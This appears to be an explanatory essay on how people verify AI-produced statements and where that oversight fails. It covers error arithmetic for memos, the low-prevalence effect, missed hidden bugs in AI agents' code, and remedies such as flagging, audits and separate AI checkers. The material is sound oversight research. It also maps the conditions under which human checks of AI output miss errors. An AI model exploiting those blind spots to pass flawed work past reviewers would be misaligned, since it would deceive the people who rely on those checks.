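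Suppose an AI supplies 40 statements for a memo, such as what a court decided or how many patients took part in a trial, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Checking a statement takes 5 minutes and catches 90% of errors, so a checked statement still has a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If the expert checks ten statements at random, the chance that an error remains is 1 − 0.98³⁰ × 0.998¹⁰, or about 47%. The last column repeats the calculation for a better AI that gets only 0.5% of statements wrong.

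| Statements checked | Time | Chance of an error remaining (2% wrong) | Chance of an error remaining (0.5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 55% | 18% |
| A random 10 | 50 minutes | 47% | 14% |
| All 40 | 200 minutes | 8% | 2% |

Checking a quarter of the statements does little to protect a single memo, because one error among the other 30 is enough to spoil it. The better AI makes the memo much safer but also makes checking less rewarding. The checker comes across one error in every 200 statements instead of one in every 50, or one in about 17 hours of checking instead of 4. Under the checking rule, looking up each statement is justified only if a missed error would do harm equal to more than 18 hours of work, up from less than 5.

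The figures in the last column also hold only if the checker stays just as alert. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 60% because errors had become so rare, each checked statement would again have a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and the memo would be no safer than with the worse AI and the more alert checker.

All these figures assume that errors occur independently, which is often untrue. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three AI tools on questions about supplied documents and found that hallucinations tended to cluster, although it covered only 40 responses. Suppose the memo takes four statements from each of ten sources, and the AI misreads 2% of sources and gets all four statements wrong when it does. Each statement still has a 2% chance of being wrong, but the chance of at least one error in the memo falls to 18%. Checking one statement per source would take 50 minutes and cut the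 chance of an error in the memo to about 2%, provided the expert also checked the other three whenever one was wrong. It therefore makes sense to spread a partial check across the sources.

Checking the 40 statements will not reveal a source that the search missed. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a medical review, notes that omissions are harder to detect than visible errors. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that clinicians will not recover a finding that an AI leaves out, because they tend to defer to automated advice. This prediction is inferred from earlier research on automation bias, but it fits how people usually check work, which is by looking at what is on the page.

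### Catching errors that rarely occur

Most research on rare errors concerns images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations. They did not become reliably worse at telling a target from other objects. The effect was not significantly smaller for professional radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. The true effect may be smaller than reported, because smaller studies found larger effects and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half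 of the eligible comparisons. Most of the experiments used target rates between 2% and 5%, so the memo's 2% error rate is within the usual range, but few went as low as 0.5%.

The effect was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Usually there had been nothing to find, so the feedback presumably strengthened their expectation of finding nothing. A lawyer who looks up citations gets the same kind of feedback, since nearly every lookup confirms that the case exists.

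Boredom may contribute to misses as much as expectation does. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter 1,420 times and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. If this is right, shorter checking sessions might help more than warnings to be careful, though the experiment didn't test either.

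Checking a citation is different from scanning a picture. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and gets no result will probably notice, however rare invented cases are. The findings are more relevant to misread sources, where the checker has to notice that the memo's account of a passage is slightly wrong.

People can also miss errors when they are common, as an experiment with code shows. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to supervise an AI agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two others, and passed the test but contained a hidden mistake in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

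Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which there were results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a mistake as when they fixed one, so a supervisor's assurance that the code looks fine is weak evidence that it is. Time was a better indicator, as participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they missed it. The share fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

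A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the pattern may not be real.

### Full articles, extracts and an AI's explanation

The material a checker sees also matters. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people checked an AI's answers with the help of the full article, three matching paragraphs or an AI explanation. Overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, differences that could be due to chance. But because about 30% of the answers were wrong, the overall accuracy and the share of answers each group accepted together imply how many errors it caught:

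accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2 × share of errors caught − 1)

The group with the full article was right on 85.7% of answers and accepted 71.5%, which gives a catch rate of about 74%. The table shows approximate figures for all three groups.

| Checking aid | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
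| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People worked faster with the explanations but missed most of the errors. If they checked all 40 statements in the memo example at these catch rates, the chance that an error remained would be 19% with the full article, 14% with the paragraphs and 38% with the explanations.

Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide with an AI that is usually right. If only 2% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those with AI explanations would be right 97% of the time and those with the paragraphs 84%. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 98% of the time, so an employer who judged checkers by their accuracy would reward the ones who caught the fewest errors.

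Irons and colleagues relate their results to earlier research on automation, which found that automating the gathering of information often helps people, while automating the decision makes them less able to detect errors. This supports the professions' division of labour up to a point. But the paragraphs in the experiment were exact extracts, which could leave information out but not invent it, whereas an AI summary of the same article can do both.

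### What each remedy can catch

A memo may contain factual errors, or the AI may draw the wrong conclusion from the facts, and few remedies deal with both problems.

| Remedy | Errors it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Judgment | Time to form a view |
| Flagging weak retrieval | Retrieval, including some gaps | Less attention to unflagged items |
| Showing whether a source proves a claim | Retrieval, especially misread sources | More reading, or a better tool |
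| Second independent search | Retrieval, especially omissions | Another search and more material to sift |
| Sampled audits | Retrieval, and judgments with known outcomes | Regular checking that finds few errors |
| Separate AI checker | Retrieval, and some judgments | False alarms and shared mistakes |

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't later mistake the AI's idea for their own. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues on ways to get people to think before accepting an AI's answer, such as making them wait for it. People relied less on wrong advice but liked these systems less than easier ones. The evidence that doctors should form their opinion first is weaker, since the trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

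Forming a careful view before seeing the AI's answer may take as long as doing the task without AI. Writing that view down may also make people less willing to change it, and the radiologists who read chest X-rays already gave their own readings too much weight. But the practice also helps an employer find out whether its staff can tell good advice from bad. If it records first answers, AI answers and final answers, it can calculate RAIR and RSR once the right answers are known.

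Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output does little to help people check retrieval, because nobody will already have a view on whether a particular citation is real. Before running the search, a lawyer could still list the authorities they expect to see, which would give them a chance to notice if one is missing.

**Flagging weak retrieval.** A system can warn the user when it has found little relevant material. CORA's answers to dermatology questions were much less accurate when physicians saw no support for them in its sources. Suppose such flags mark 10 of the memo's 40 statements, and those 10 contain 70% of the errors. Checking only the flagged statements would leave a 26% chance of an error, compared with 47% after checking 10 at random. Either check would take 50 minutes.

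How well an AI's errors can be singled out may matter as much as how many it makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

Flagging an AI's doubtful answers shows people where to look but doesn't help them find the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers passed 122 questions to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The flags were useful, since the AI had answered 76 of the questions wrong. But showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and by only 5 where it was wrong, and the 5-point gain could be due to chance. A person who receives a flagged question probably needs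 the original sources more than the AI's best guesses.

The dermatologists often accepted wrong advice when a cited passage seemed to support it, so a link to a relevant document is not enough. A better tool would show the exact words or figures that establish a claim, or indicate that it found none.

Having AI find the evidence and people judge it works well when the question is narrow. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt claims that a court may grant because the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers have to confirm specific points, such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, and the tool pointed them to evidence in the file. With the tool, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, 47% fewer about the last payment and 48% fewer about the address. They took 24% to 34% less time, although the saving was not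 significant for two of the points.

Whether a precedent supports an argument is less clear than whether a payment date is in the file, so a system that labels the precedent "proof" has made a legal judgment that the lawyer then has to check. The label could do harm if it makes the lawyer less likely to open the case. For such claims, it is probably safer to show the passage with enough context for the lawyer to decide.

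**A second independent search** is the only remedy that deals directly with what the first search missed. If each search finds 80% of the relevant sources, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 96%.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many sources both searches missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose each search finds 40 relevant sources and 32 appear in both. The second search found 80% of the first one's sources, so it probably found about 80% of all the relevant sources, which suggests there are about 50. Together the two searches found 48, leaving about two. This estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to find the famous sources and miss the obscure ones.

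An independent check is hard to get. Two AI systems that use the same database share its gaps, and models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. An unaided person might be more independent but can miss far more. In one test, the human baseline found less than a quarter of the studies in published reviews. Searching a different database with different terms would probably help more than using a different chatbot.

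A second person can also check the same material, although the evidence on this comes from visual search and is mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that adding a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets in some experiments but not in others, and may be too expensive in practice.

How checkers' opinions are combined matters too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority vote of seven people missed even more. A majority vote repeats any mistake that most of the voters make. It would be better to follow up any error that even one checker reports. Two people who each catch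 half the errors independently would then catch three-quarters, though there would be more false alarms.

Auditing a random ten of a memo's 40 statements does little to protect that memo. Checking the other 30 whenever the sample contains an error lowers the chance of a remaining error only from 47% to about 40%. This is because, if errors are independent, a mistake in the sample doesn't make mistakes in the other statements more likely.

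Samples are more useful for measuring how often the AI is wrong. An office that checks ten statements in each of 30 memos and finds no errors can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of the AI's statements are wrong, and would notice if a new model were much worse. This takes 25 hours for the 30 memos, compared with 100 for checking everything. Audits of judgments work only where the right answer eventually becomes known, as it does for many diagnoses but few lawsuits. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends periodic audits of AI output against source records but cites no evidence that they reduce harm.

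An office can also plant errors to keep checkers alert, much as airports project images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets, without more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays with a known target and feedback to every 250 real ones. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets resembled the real ones. Planting invented cases in a memo might therefore help lawyers spot other invented cases but not real cases that the memo misreads.

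Other studies found drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce missed targets. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off among 290 people labelling cells on a medical app. Real cancerous cells made up 20% of the images. When half of the images used for feedback were cancerous, people missed fewer of these cells but raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases did not detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. Planting errors in real work also carries the risk that some will be left in, so someone has to make sure that every one is removed.

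A separate AI can check every statement in a memo for very little money. Suppose it finds 84% of the errors, about the rate at which GPT-5 found planted errors in legal briefs, and wrongly flags 5% of correct statements. A person would then check only the two or three flagged statements per memo, which would take about 13 minutes and leave an 18% chance that the memo still contains an error. Checking every statement by hand would reduce that chance to 8% but take 200 minutes.

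This is the cheapest protection of the six, but it becomes less useful as the first AI improves. About three-quarters of the flags are false alarms when 2% of statements are wrong, and 92% are when 0.5% are wrong. A person who keeps finding nothing may start to dismiss the flags. The remaining errors are also likely to be the subtle ones that GPT-5 was worst at finding.

People can easily overestimate how many of a document's errors a checker finds, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in real documents. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes one way to test a tool that looks for mistakes in AI research papers. The researchers reviewed 316 possible mistakes the tool had flagged in 60 published papers to see how many were real. To find out how many it missed, they inserted 90 mistakes into other papers. The second test measures only how well the tool finds the kinds of mistakes that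 people think to plant.

A checker also needs the right instructions. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact the same model produced both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had instructed it to justify each answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. Participants trusted these explanations no more than other groups trusted the paragraphs or the full article, but they trusted the AI that supplied the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article. The result is weak evidence about checkers built to look for errors, but it shows that a second opinion that isn't independent can do harm by giving people unwarranted trust in an AI.

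An AI checker works best alongside some ordinary review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI-guided review with and without ordinary review for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached their target with AI-guided review alone, and 27 did when staff also reviewed cases the AI had not flagged. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review caught some of the errors the AI missed, but it could not catch flagged errors that staff failed to correct, because the simulation included no second review of flagged cases.

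When an AI makes a judgment, a second AI can point out a consideration that the first one ignored, but agreement between them is weak evidence because models share so many errors. A person still has to decide which is right, and that takes skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues on a firm that gives up some current output to keep its workers engaged, because this builds the skill they need when AI fails. A law firm that considered only current output might not spend years training junior lawyers to find misread precedents if software finds most of them. It would then have fewer people who can recognise the ones the software misses.
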